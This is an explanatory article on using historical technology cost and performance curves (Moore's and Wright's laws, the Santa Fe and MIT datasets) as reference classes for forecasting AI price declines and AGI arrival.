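# Choosing reference classes for AI progress from historical technology performance curves

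## Reference classes and performance curves

Reference class forecasting predicts how a new case will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use this method because AI's own record is short, while older technologies such as transistors, solar panels and aircraft have decades of data on how fast they became cheaper or better. If AI improves roughly as they did, that data is evidence about where AI will be in five or twenty years. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will follow this pattern and about which of the older technologies it resembles.

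### The outside view and the inside view

The method grew out of the psychology of judgment. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes persuading officials at Israel's Ministry of Education in the 1970s that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. His team included teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum development expert. They met every Friday afternoon for about a year, outlined the syllabus, drafted a couple of chapters and felt they were doing well.

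Everyone on the team then estimated how long the rest would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months, according to the account in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). Somebody asked the curriculum expert to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. He recalled, with some discomfort, that about 40% of them had given up. The rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

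The expert already knew all of this when he wrote down his own guess. For that guess he took the inside view, projecting forward from this team's plan and progress. When the question turned to other teams, he forecast the same project again by taking the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the case and looking at how similar cases ended.

One anecdote, with a reference class drawn from one man's memory, is weak evidence, but experiments support the same conclusion. Flyvbjerg describes a group of new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Experimenters first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high.

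Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for public works, where cost forecasts have been poor for as long as anyone has kept records. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over 70 years. His procedure has three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
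2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Flyvbjerg had data on 172 completed road projects. Of these, 80% overran their budgets by 32% or less, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget adds 32% to the estimate, which he calls an uplift. For rail, the uplift is 57% for an 80% chance and 40% for a 50% chance.

The first recorded use came in October 2004, on a planned second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost and got £357 million for even odds and £400 million for 80% confidence. They had found no blunder in the promoter's estimate, and in fact thought it rigorously prepared. Their objection was that rail projects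 with estimates like this one usually cost more. (The exercise could not show that £400 million was right, since nobody had built the line.)

Forecasters can still use details of the case to adjust the estimate. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a smaller uplift only if they had evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues on the past projects did. He also thinks many bad forecasts are deliberate, because cities competing for funds gain from a low estimate, and an outside view helps little if the forecaster does not want to be accurate.

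Forecasts of technology have the same problem. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They would still use expert opinion alongside forecasts from historical data.

Flyvbjerg concedes two limits that matter a good deal for AI. An outside view may miss an outcome beyond all precedent, and a suitable class is harder to find when the project involves a new and unfamiliar technology. Most of his own projects, such as tramways, were new only to the people running them, because others had built similar ones before.

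### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and the classes give different answers. In Flyvbjerg's categories, a guided bus, which follows a fixed guideway, counts as a road scheme if it runs on wheels and a rail scheme if it runs on tracks. For 80% confidence, a £100 million scheme therefore needs a budget of £132 million as road or £157 million as rail. Flyvbjerg supported his categories with statistical tests, so the boundary is not arbitrary, but the £25 million difference depends on whether a guided bus overruns its budget like a trunk road or like a high-speed railway.

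Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of it. Many think it affects only frequentists, who define an event's probability as how often it happens in some class of cases and so must say which class. Hájek's argument also covers subjectivists, who define probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, forecasters must still choose a class even when they present a number as only a personal estimate.

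Narrowing the class does not solve the problem either, because each added requirement of similarity removes cases until only the case at hand remains, and its outcome is not yet known. Flyvbjerg's first step requires a class that is both broad and comparable, but it includes no rule for trading one off against the other. The classes proposed for AI differ widely. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, mentions the industrial revolution, biological evolution and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

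### Performance curves

When the question is how fast something improves, the outcomes in the reference class are performance curves. A performance curve tracks one measure of a technology over time or over cumulative production. The usual measure is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a ton of aluminium, a transistor, or a watt of solar capacity.

Unit cost is a crude measure of technological progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that computers also vary in speed, storage capacity and size, and that a transistor in a modern chip is quite different from the separate component of earlier decades. They use unit cost anyway because it is available for very different products, which lets them compare beer with memory chips.

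Analysts nearly always plot these curves on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, if a product costs $100 and becomes 10% cheaper every year, its price plotted against time on this scale is a straight line.

| Year | Cost | Fall in dollars since the row above | Natural logarithm of cost | Fall in the logarithm since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
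| 0 | $100.00 | – | 4.61 | – |
| 10 | $34.87 | $65.13 | 3.55 | 1.05 |
| 20 | $12.16 | $22.71 | 2.50 | 1.05 |
| 30 | $4.24 | $7.92 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| 40 | $1.48 | $2.76 | 0.39 | 1.05 |

If a product's price starts at $100 and falls by about 65% every decade, it drops by $65 in the first decade but by less than $3 in the fourth. Progress therefore seems to slow on a plot in dollars, although the rate of improvement is constant. The natural logarithm of the price falls by 1.05 every decade, so plotting it gives a straight line whose slope is the rate of improvement, and a real speed-up or slowdown appears as a bend.

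A linear scale can be useless for real data. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. On a chart one metre tall with a linear scale from zero to the 1956 price, the 2013 price would sit less than half a millimetre above the bottom.

Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of three or so over 150 years with no trend, and after inflation coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times more expensive. The coal and solar figures cover the price of coal and of modules, not the full cost of a power station or a rooftop system. These histories raise the reference class problem again in a different form. For a forecaster in the late 1950s, when nuclear power and solar cells were both new, the right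 forecast for the cost of a new source of electricity was a rise by a factor of two or three if nuclear power turned out to be the better guide, or a fall by a factor of two thousand if solar cells did.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two simple formulas describe most of the curves that do fall. The better known takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. Researchers have since generalized the idea to the unit cost of any technology:

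cost = A · exp(−mt)

Here *t* is the time in years, *A* is the cost at the start and *m* is the rate of improvement. The product in the table has *A* = $100 and *m* = 0.105, because exp(−0.105) is 0.90. Each technology has its own *m*. Nagy and colleagues name beer and offshore gas pipelines among those that follow the formula but improve more slowly than computers.

Theodore Wright, an aviation businessman, published the other formula in 1936, well before Moore's. In Hear This Idea's *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, a podcast interview, Farmer summarizes what Wright had noticed: each time an aircraft plant doubled the number of planes it had ever made, the cost of making one dropped by about 20%. As a formula:

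cost = B · (cumulative production)^(−w)

*B* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* determines the saving each time cumulative production doubles. A 20% saving means that 2^(−w) = 0.8, so *w* is about 0.32. If the hundredth plane costs $100,000, the two-hundredth costs $80,000 and the four-hundredth $64,000. Each doubling takes twice as many planes as the last, so a mature product gets cheaper slowly even if the saving per doubling stays the same. Wright's law gives a straight line when cost and cumulative production are both plotted on logarithmic axes.

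Wright's law relates cost only to cumulative production, whereas Moore's law relates it only to time. Under Moore's law, costs therefore fall regardless of how much anyone builds or spends. People commonly interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, with cumulative production as a proxy for the effort people have put in.

The two formulas nevertheless coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production is C · exp(gt), Wright's formula makes the cost a constant times exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. For example, a technology that saves 20% per doubling, and whose cumulative production grows by about 39% a year, becomes 10% cheaper every year. A forecaster cannot tell from its cost record alone which law applies.

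The choice between the two laws matters once output stops growing. If annual output of that technology levelled off tomorrow, its cost would fall by about 37% over the next ten years under Wright's law and by 65% under Moore's law.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) conclude in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that Moore's law is more convenient for forecasting costs at a given date if business goes on as usual. Wright's law can also guide policy, such as whether to subsidize production, provided that production causes the savings. Causation may run partly the other way, since people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Tests on past data are needed to judge how well each law predicts costs that forecasters had not yet seen.

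### Rate questions and arrival questions

Both laws apply only to technologies that already exist. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if its unit had kept the same function and they could find cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years. These data suit rate questions, which are about how fast an existing measure will change, such as what a solar module will cost in 2035 or how long a programming task AI will be able to complete in two years.

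An arrival question asks when something that has never existed will first exist. Examples are when a fusion plant will first sell electricity at a profit, and when there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. Something that does not exist has no unit cost or cumulative production, so the useful data are lists of things that people have tried to invent or prove, with the number of years each took. The lists must include the attempts that have not succeeded. The curriculum expert's answer had the right form for such a question because it gave a 40% chance of never finishing as well as a range of dates.

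In the Hear This Idea interview, Farmer says that nobody foresaw the particular breakthroughs behind better chips, although the performance they would deliver was predictable. He recalls a chip designer who said that he and his colleagues repeatedly felt stuck until somebody had an idea. On this account, predicting the rate of improvement was fairly easy, but predicting when someone would invent the next trick was close to hopeless.

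Forecasters often try to predict when a technology will arrive by choosing a level on a performance curve and estimating when the curve will reach it. This works when the level is well defined. In 2010 Farmer forecast that solar power would be cheaper than coal-fired electricity by 2020, and he says he was right. Both prices had long records, and "cheaper" needed no interpretation. Forecasting AGI this way also requires an argument that a certain score on a certain measure amounts to AGI, and that argument has to come from outside the performance curve.

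A forecaster who wants to learn about AI from older technologies first has to decide whether to forecast a measure with a historical record or an event without one. The next steps are to find data and decide which of the technologies in it are comparable to AI. For a question about rates, the forecaster must also choose a curve, since a straight line on a logarithmic scale is only one option, and check how far ahead such curves have held in the past. Some technologies stagnate for decades and then take off, and some sought-after inventions fail to appear year after year, so the forecaster needs a view on what a long wait implies. Finally, the forecaster has to combine the answers from several reference classes into one probability distribution.

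## Deciding what about AI to forecast

To apply older technologies' rates of improvement to AI, a forecaster needs to measure both in the same units. Most records of older technologies track the price of a fixed unit, such as dollars per watt, but AI companies usually report progress as test scores. It makes little sense to ask whether a rise in score from 60% to 80% in a year is faster or slower than a 10% fall in the price per watt. The comparison has to start from something that AI companies sell, priced in a unit that means the same thing from one year to the next.

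### Units that keep their meaning

Transistors come close to meeting that condition. A transistor is a switch, so a chip with twice as many has twice as much of the same thing, and dividing the chip's price by its transistor count gives a price per transistor. This price understates progress because modern transistors also switch faster and use less power, but it measures roughly the same thing over several decades.

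Televisions are much harder to compare over time. A set from the 1950s had a small black-and-white picture, and a current one has a large colour screen. In an invented example, an ordinary set costs $400 in one year and $400 twenty years later, when its screen has four times the area. The price per television is unchanged, but the price per square inch has fallen by 75%, or about 0.07 a year in natural logarithms. The original set has no current price because nobody makes it.

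Statisticians have two ways of handling changes in product quality when they build price indexes. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. If manufacturers deliver improvements as new products at the old price, this index records almost no change. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as screen size, and tracks the price of a constant bundle of characteristics. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of microprocessors in which the matched-model index understated the fall in prices once chip makers stopped cutting the posted prices of chips already on sale.

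AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Tokens are easy to count, like transistors, but their quality changes over time, like that of televisions. A token from a 2026 model comes from a far more capable system than one from 2023. Newer models also use more tokens, because reasoning models write out long working before they answer. If the price per token halves while the tokens per answer quadruple, the answer costs twice as much.

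Zhu applied both kinds of index to AI, using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability estimated from 4,605 scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by only 0.07 a year in logs. Prices adjusted for ability fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose a little, so the whole adjusted decline came from new models being more capable. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when developers had just released cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano.

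### The price of a fixed score

Another solution is to measure the cost of a fixed result. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, does this for five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It measures the cost per question answered at a given level of accuracy.

*当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, outlines how Roodman's study found the lowest cost of reaching a given score. A single model can run on different budgets and may answer better with a larger one, so each model has a curve of cost against score. Roodman overlaid the curves of many models. The price of a chosen score at any date is the lowest cost at which some model available then reaches it. Repeating this for later dates gives a price series much like the one for solar modules.

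The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), gives rates of 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline is not always smooth. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

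Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The cost fell more than 80-fold a year, several times the average rate, so this example is at the fast end of the range.

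Prices tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later, they fall 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The 13-fold figure averages over scores of different ages, so applying it to a score that models first reached two years ago will probably overestimate the drop.

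### Thirteen-fold a year beside the older technologies

Yearly factors are easier to compare when converted to the rate *m* in Moore's law. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, exp(−*m*) = 1/13, so *m* = ln 13, or about 2.57. By this measure, the price of reaching a fixed AI score has fallen about 24 times as fast as the price of solar modules, whose *m* is about 0.105.

Roodman and Bye make four comparisons of this kind. They put the AI rate at 4 times that of DNA sequencing, 6 times that of computing, 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity. These are ratios of logarithmic rates. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is 0.14 a year in logs, and 2.57 divided by 0.14 is about 18. In plainer terms, batteries took about 18 years to become 13 times cheaper, and a fixed AI score took one. Dividing 2.57 by each ratio gives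 the rates that the comparisons imply:

| Technology | Period | AI's rate as a multiple of this one | Implied yearly fall in the logarithm | Implied yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fixed score | since 2023 | 1 | 2.57 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | more than two decades | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

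The choice of start and end dates can change an average a good deal. Roodman and Bye give no reason in their summary for stopping the electricity series in 1973 or the computing series in 2001, but neither date seems to favour AI. Electricity became more expensive in many countries after the 1973 oil shock, so a longer series would probably make its progress look slower. For computing, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that AI hardware of a given performance has recently become 30% cheaper a year. That is 0.36 in logs, slightly below the 0.43 for 1940 to 2001.

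The periods also differ in length, which is a bigger problem. The measured AI record covers about three and a half years near the beginning of the technology's commercial life. (Roodman and Bye think the same rate goes back to late 2021, on coarser evidence.) The battery figure averages fast and slow stretches over 33 years, and the computing figure does so over about 60. An older technology could therefore have matched AI's pace for three years, and AI's own average may fall as the record gets longer. A fairer test would compare AI with the first few years, or the fastest few years, of each older technology.

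### Slower estimates

Gundlach and colleagues looked at the same kind of price and found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They took old token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mathematics test called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software bugs to fix. Then they fitted a regression:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · (score) + β₂ · (time)

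The score enters the equation on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost for models with equal scores, so it corresponds to −*m*. The fit includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
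|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall at all.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower price declines than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. They priced whole benchmark runs, while Epoch AI priced tokens. Their analysis started in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

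The first reason cannot explain the gap with Roodman's newer 13-fold figure, because that study also prices the whole answer. The difference in dates still applies. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, so they miss GPT-5.6 Luna and the price drop on FrontierMath. Roodman's study also uses different benchmarks, adding chess and leaving out software, and prices the same model at several reasoning budgets. The gap is modest given the uncertainty, since 13 is inside the interval for AIME and just above the one for GPQA Diamond, but it matters a lot over long horizons. After five years, a price that falls 5-fold a year is about 3,000 times lower, and one that falls 13-fold a year is about 370,000 times lower.

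Zhu's 0.51 a year is further from Roodman's measure, because it describes the price per token across the whole market, including models that nobody would choose for their price, and starts only in 2025. Zhu's closest equivalent is the lowest price per token among models above a set level of ability. This fell by 0.46 a year in logs for models above the January 2025 median and by 0.84 for models above the 75th percentile, both well short of 2.57. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

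Part of the price decline may also be a poor guide to the future. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about 3-fold a year. They looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for a markup, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attribute the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and to competition squeezing profit margins, but margins can shrink only so far. Zhu also warns that prices may not follow costs closely when companies subsidize their products or price them strategically.

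### What the price of a fixed score leaves out

The price of last year's ability can fall whether the frontier, meaning the best that any model can do, is advancing quickly or slowly. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI agents, points out that a score has a finite cost only for a model that can reach it. Some evidence suggests that new models mainly reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price. Measures of the frontier exist, such as the time horizon and Epoch AI's index that combines many benchmarks, but their units have no equivalent in the price records of older technologies.

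Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model of the day on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive every year. They explain that the computation needed for a record score can grow faster than the price of computation falls. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper, but one more percentage point on a test requires 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software.

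The price customers pay is a separate series. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. In the last weeks of that period, frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45%, so some of the price drop may come from businesses choosing weaker models rather than from the same models getting cheaper.

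A fixed score can also lose its meaning when the benchmark's questions leak into training text. A small, cheap model can then reach the score without the ability it once indicated, so the price of the score falls faster than the price of the ability. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on the ability scale, and six showed signs consistent with leakage. Removing these six barely changed the models' ranking (correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in price dropped from 0.75 to 0.35 under one statistical treatment and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another. A price index depends on how far apart the models are, and the suspect benchmarks had exaggerated those distances.

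### From a measure to an event

AGI is an event, so it does not appear in any of these series. Price trends help forecast one part of its definition, that AI must cost no more than a person. Suppose a model can already do a task, but uses $50,000 of computation where a skilled person charges $50. The price has to fall 1,000-fold, or 6.9 in natural logs. This would take 2.7 years at Roodman's rate of 2.57 a year, 4.3 years at Gundlach and colleagues' 5-fold a year (1.61 in logs), and 13.5 years at Zhu's 0.51, provided the number of tokens stays the same.

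For a task that no model can do at any price, there is no starting price for this calculation. The forecaster instead needs a measure of ability and a level on it that counts as AGI. A forecaster might assume, for example, that AI which can complete month-long software projects could also do virtually any other cognitive work. METR describes when this inference would be sound. If an agent that matches what people do in a given time on some tasks also matched them on all others, one could predict its performance on a new task without testing it. Forecasters can't determine from a software benchmark whether an agent would reach the same level at running a laboratory or negotiating a contract.

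The level to forecast also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. A model that scores 75% on an exam gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and few employers would accept that error rate from a person whose work they could not check. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a performance curve, past and future, and still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive, because one of them requires a much lower error rate.

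A forecaster who distrusts every proposed level can avoid choosing one by forecasting only when AGI will arrive, based solely on the records of other inventions. But this ignores all the evidence in the price and ability records about how fast AI is improving.

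## The datasets of past technological improvement

Forecasters can estimate how fast technologies usually improve from two main collections of data. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute gathered records of what products cost, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered records of how well devices perform. The MIT group later used patents to estimate rates of improvement for technologies that nobody had measured. The typical rate in the MIT data is more than twice that in the Santa Fe data, largely because the two contain different technologies.

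### The Santa Fe cost records

Nagy and colleagues built the Performance Curve Database from research articles, government reports and market research. It covered 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They included any technology they could find that met the conditions described earlier (a unit that kept its function, and ten unbroken years of cost and production figures).

The database is therefore far from a random sample of technologies. It covers products for which somebody published a price and an output figure every year, and these are mostly standardized goods. Nagy and colleagues think the series almost certainly contain significant measurement errors that they cannot quantify, and they rely on having many independent series to keep the biases random. Having many series helps with isolated errors, such as a mistyped price, but not with a bias that all the series share.

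Farmer and Lafond started from the same database, removed series that were too similar to each other and added a few from elsewhere, such as the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. The resulting set covers 66 technologies: 43 chemicals, 10 from energy, 4 kinds of computer and electronic hardware, 4 consumer goods, 4 foods and DNA sequencing. The series range in length from 8 years (sorbitol, a sweetener) to 79 (American milk), with a median of 16. Lafond and colleagues later used a very similar set of 51. Studies based on the sets of 62, 66 and 51 technologies use much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

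The 66 series are also getting old. The most convenient source for them, Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, covers 1929 to 2013. INET Oxford, the economics institute where Farmer leads a programme on forecasting technological change, says the data needed to understand innovation are still lacking. The programme plans a new public collection, which Our World in Data will host, and AI is one of its two subjects.

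### Rates by technology

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond calculated the drift, which is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and the volatility, which is the standard deviation of those yearly changes. The drift is negative when the product gets cheaper. Solar modules have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so in about two years out of three the change in price was between a 22% fall and a 5% rise.

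| Technology | Years of data | Drift (yearly change in log cost) | Yearly change in cost | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −0.45 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | −30% | 0.29 |
| Photovoltaics | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
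| Typical chemicals (28 of the 43) | 10 to 26 | −0.05 to −0.10 | −5% to −10% | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | −0.07 | −7% | 0.08 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −0.04 | −4% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | +1% | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

Of the 66 technologies, five improved very fast and 61 slowly, with a gap between laser diodes at −0.36 and polyester fibre at −0.12. Faster technologies also tend to be more erratic. In a straight-line fit, volatility is about 0.02 plus three quarters of the rate of decline.

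When the yearly changes are added up, the values between the first and last years cancel, so the drift is just the total change in the logarithm divided by the number of years. It therefore depends entirely on where the series starts and stops. The DNA series covers 2001 to 2013, when the cost of a genome fell more than 20,000-fold. The MIT group's series for sequencing, in base pairs per dollar, covers 1970 to 2004 and gives a rate of only 0.29 a year. Magnesium appears twice among the 66, with a drift of −0.04 in a 40-year series for the primary metal and zero in a 19-year series.

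The nuclear figure needs similar care, because a rise of 0.13 a year for 20 years would make electricity about 12 times more expensive, while Farmer and Lafond describe a two- or threefold increase. Costs varied widely between nuclear plants, so a cheap plant at the start of the period or an expensive one at the end could account for much of the difference.

### How the choice of class changes the typical rate

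Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they tested each of the 66 for a significant fall in cost. The test compares the drift with the noise in the yearly changes. Thirteen showed no significant fall at the 10% level, leaving 53. The medians below come from their table of all 66.

| Reference class | Number of series | Median drift | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
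| All technologies | 66 | −0.06 | 12 |
| Only those that improved significantly | 53 | −0.07 | 10 |
| Hardware only | 4 | −0.48 | 1.5 |
| Everything except hardware and DNA sequencing | 61 | −0.05 | 14 |
| Energy only | 10 | −0.04 | 17 |

The price of a fixed AI score falls 13-fold a year, or 2.57 in logs. This log rate is about 43 times the median for all technologies and 5 times the median for hardware, so whether AI counts as an outlier or as a rather fast kind of computer hardware depends largely on the choice of reference class. The hardware class is tiny, though, and its members are related. DRAM chips consist largely of transistors, so the DRAM and transistor series partly measure the same progress.

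Chips are also an easy reference class to choose because Moore's law is famous. *Metric selection bias*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to using Moore's law as evidence about progress in general, arguing that it is a spectacular case and far from a random draw from the available measures, such as the cost of shipping a kilogram from New York to Los Angeles. The objection is weaker when a forecaster can give a reason why AI should resemble chips.

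Removing the 13 non-improvers barely changes the overall median, because most of the remaining series are chemicals. The effect is much larger in energy, where six of the ten series drop out, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, and the average rate of improvement nearly triples.

A deeper problem with using only the improvers as a reference class is that Farmer and Lafond's test uses the whole record, including what happened after a forecast would have been made. A forecaster choosing between solar cells and nuclear power in the late 1950s could not have run that test. AI has certainly improved so far, but a forecaster can't yet say whether it belongs among technologies that improved over 20 or 30 years.

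### The MIT performance records

The MIT group sorts technologies into domains. A domain is a set of devices that serve one function using one body of knowledge, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs are separate domains even though both produce light. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) analysed 28 domains. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) gives improvement rates ranging from 3% to 65% a year across 71 measures.

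Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the underlying series in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, adding magnetic materials and hybrid corn. The MIT researchers had looked for long records from credible sources, so data availability shaped this collection too. The collection has 398 observations, including 35 for solar modules but only five each for fuel cells and industrial 3D printing.

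Improvement rates vary widely here as well, from 0.012 a year in logs for hybrid corn to 0.65 for optical telecommunications. The median is about 0.15, two and a half times the median of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies. Eleven of the 30 domains fall between 0.12 and 0.36, where the Santa Fe data have nothing, so that gap probably reflects which products had price records rather than a real division between fast and slow technologies.

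The MIT median is higher mainly because of its mix of technologies. Eight of the 30 MIT domains process, store or transmit information, and none is a bulk chemical. The measures also differ. Only nine of the 30 include cost, and the rest are quantities such as energy stored per kilogram of battery. Where both groups measured the same thing, they can agree closely, as with watts of solar capacity per dollar (0.095 a year, against 0.10). But magnetic storage improved by 0.32 a year in bits per cubic centimetre in the MIT data, while hard disks improved by 0.58 a year in cost in the Santa Fe data. A forecaster would need a reason to prefer one of these rates as a guide to the price of AI.

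### Patent-based rates for 1,757 technologies

Measured domains cover less than 15% of American patents. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a way around this. A measure of how important and up to date a domain's patents are correlated with its rate of improvement (r = 0.76). Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the idea to nearly the whole patent system, in four steps:

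1. They took the 5.1 million ordinary patents that the United States granted between 1976 and mid-2015. Each belongs to classes in two separate systems, one American and one international.
2. They treated the overlap of an American class and an international class as a possible domain. For example, 20,575 patents fall both in the American class for internal combustion engines and in the international class for combustion engines. Image projectors and electrical switchboards share two patents, where chance alone would give about nine, so they discarded that pair. Domains with at least 100 patents numbered 1,757 and held 97% of all the patents.
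3. For each patent they computed its centrality, meaning how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They compared it with the same patent's centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network and turned the result into a score from 0 to 1.
4. They fitted a regression to the 30 domains with measured rates, and applied it to all 1,757.

The regression is:

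rate = c · exp(6.22X − 4.97)

*X* is the average centrality of the domain's patents three years after grant, and *c* is a correction for converting back from logarithms. A domain whose *X* is 0.1 higher than another's has an estimated rate 1.86 times as high.

Domains improve by 19% a year on average, but a few very fast ones raise that figure. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Candles, coat hangers and hammocks are near the bottom. Only 201 domains, about 11%, improve faster than computer chips, which the MIT group puts at 36.5%. These percentages are rates in an exponential formula, so 36.5% means 0.365 in logs, or 44% more performance each year. All 20 of the fastest domains involve software. The fastest, the management of client-server networks, has a rate of 228.8%, or nearly 10-fold a year, which is a little slower than AI prices have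 fallen.

The slow end of this distribution is believable, and Singh and colleagues point out that it looks much like Farmer and Lafond's. The fast end is much more doubtful. The highest measured rate among the 30 domains was 0.65, and the 20 fastest estimates are all more than twice that, so they extrapolate well beyond the data. Nobody has measured software over long periods in the way the method requires. The domain closest to software is probably electronic computation, for which the group's earlier version of the regression predicted a rate of 1.02, compared with a measured rate of 0.33. That version was off by more than a factor of two for nine of the 30 domains, even though it had been fitted to them.

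The formula uses an exponential, which is always positive, so every domain gets an improvement rate above zero and the results cannot show a technology getting worse or more expensive. The dataset leaves out domains with fewer than 100 patents, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these may include some important emerging technologies. The patents stop in 2015, before today's AI models existed.

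### Biases that make AI look exceptional

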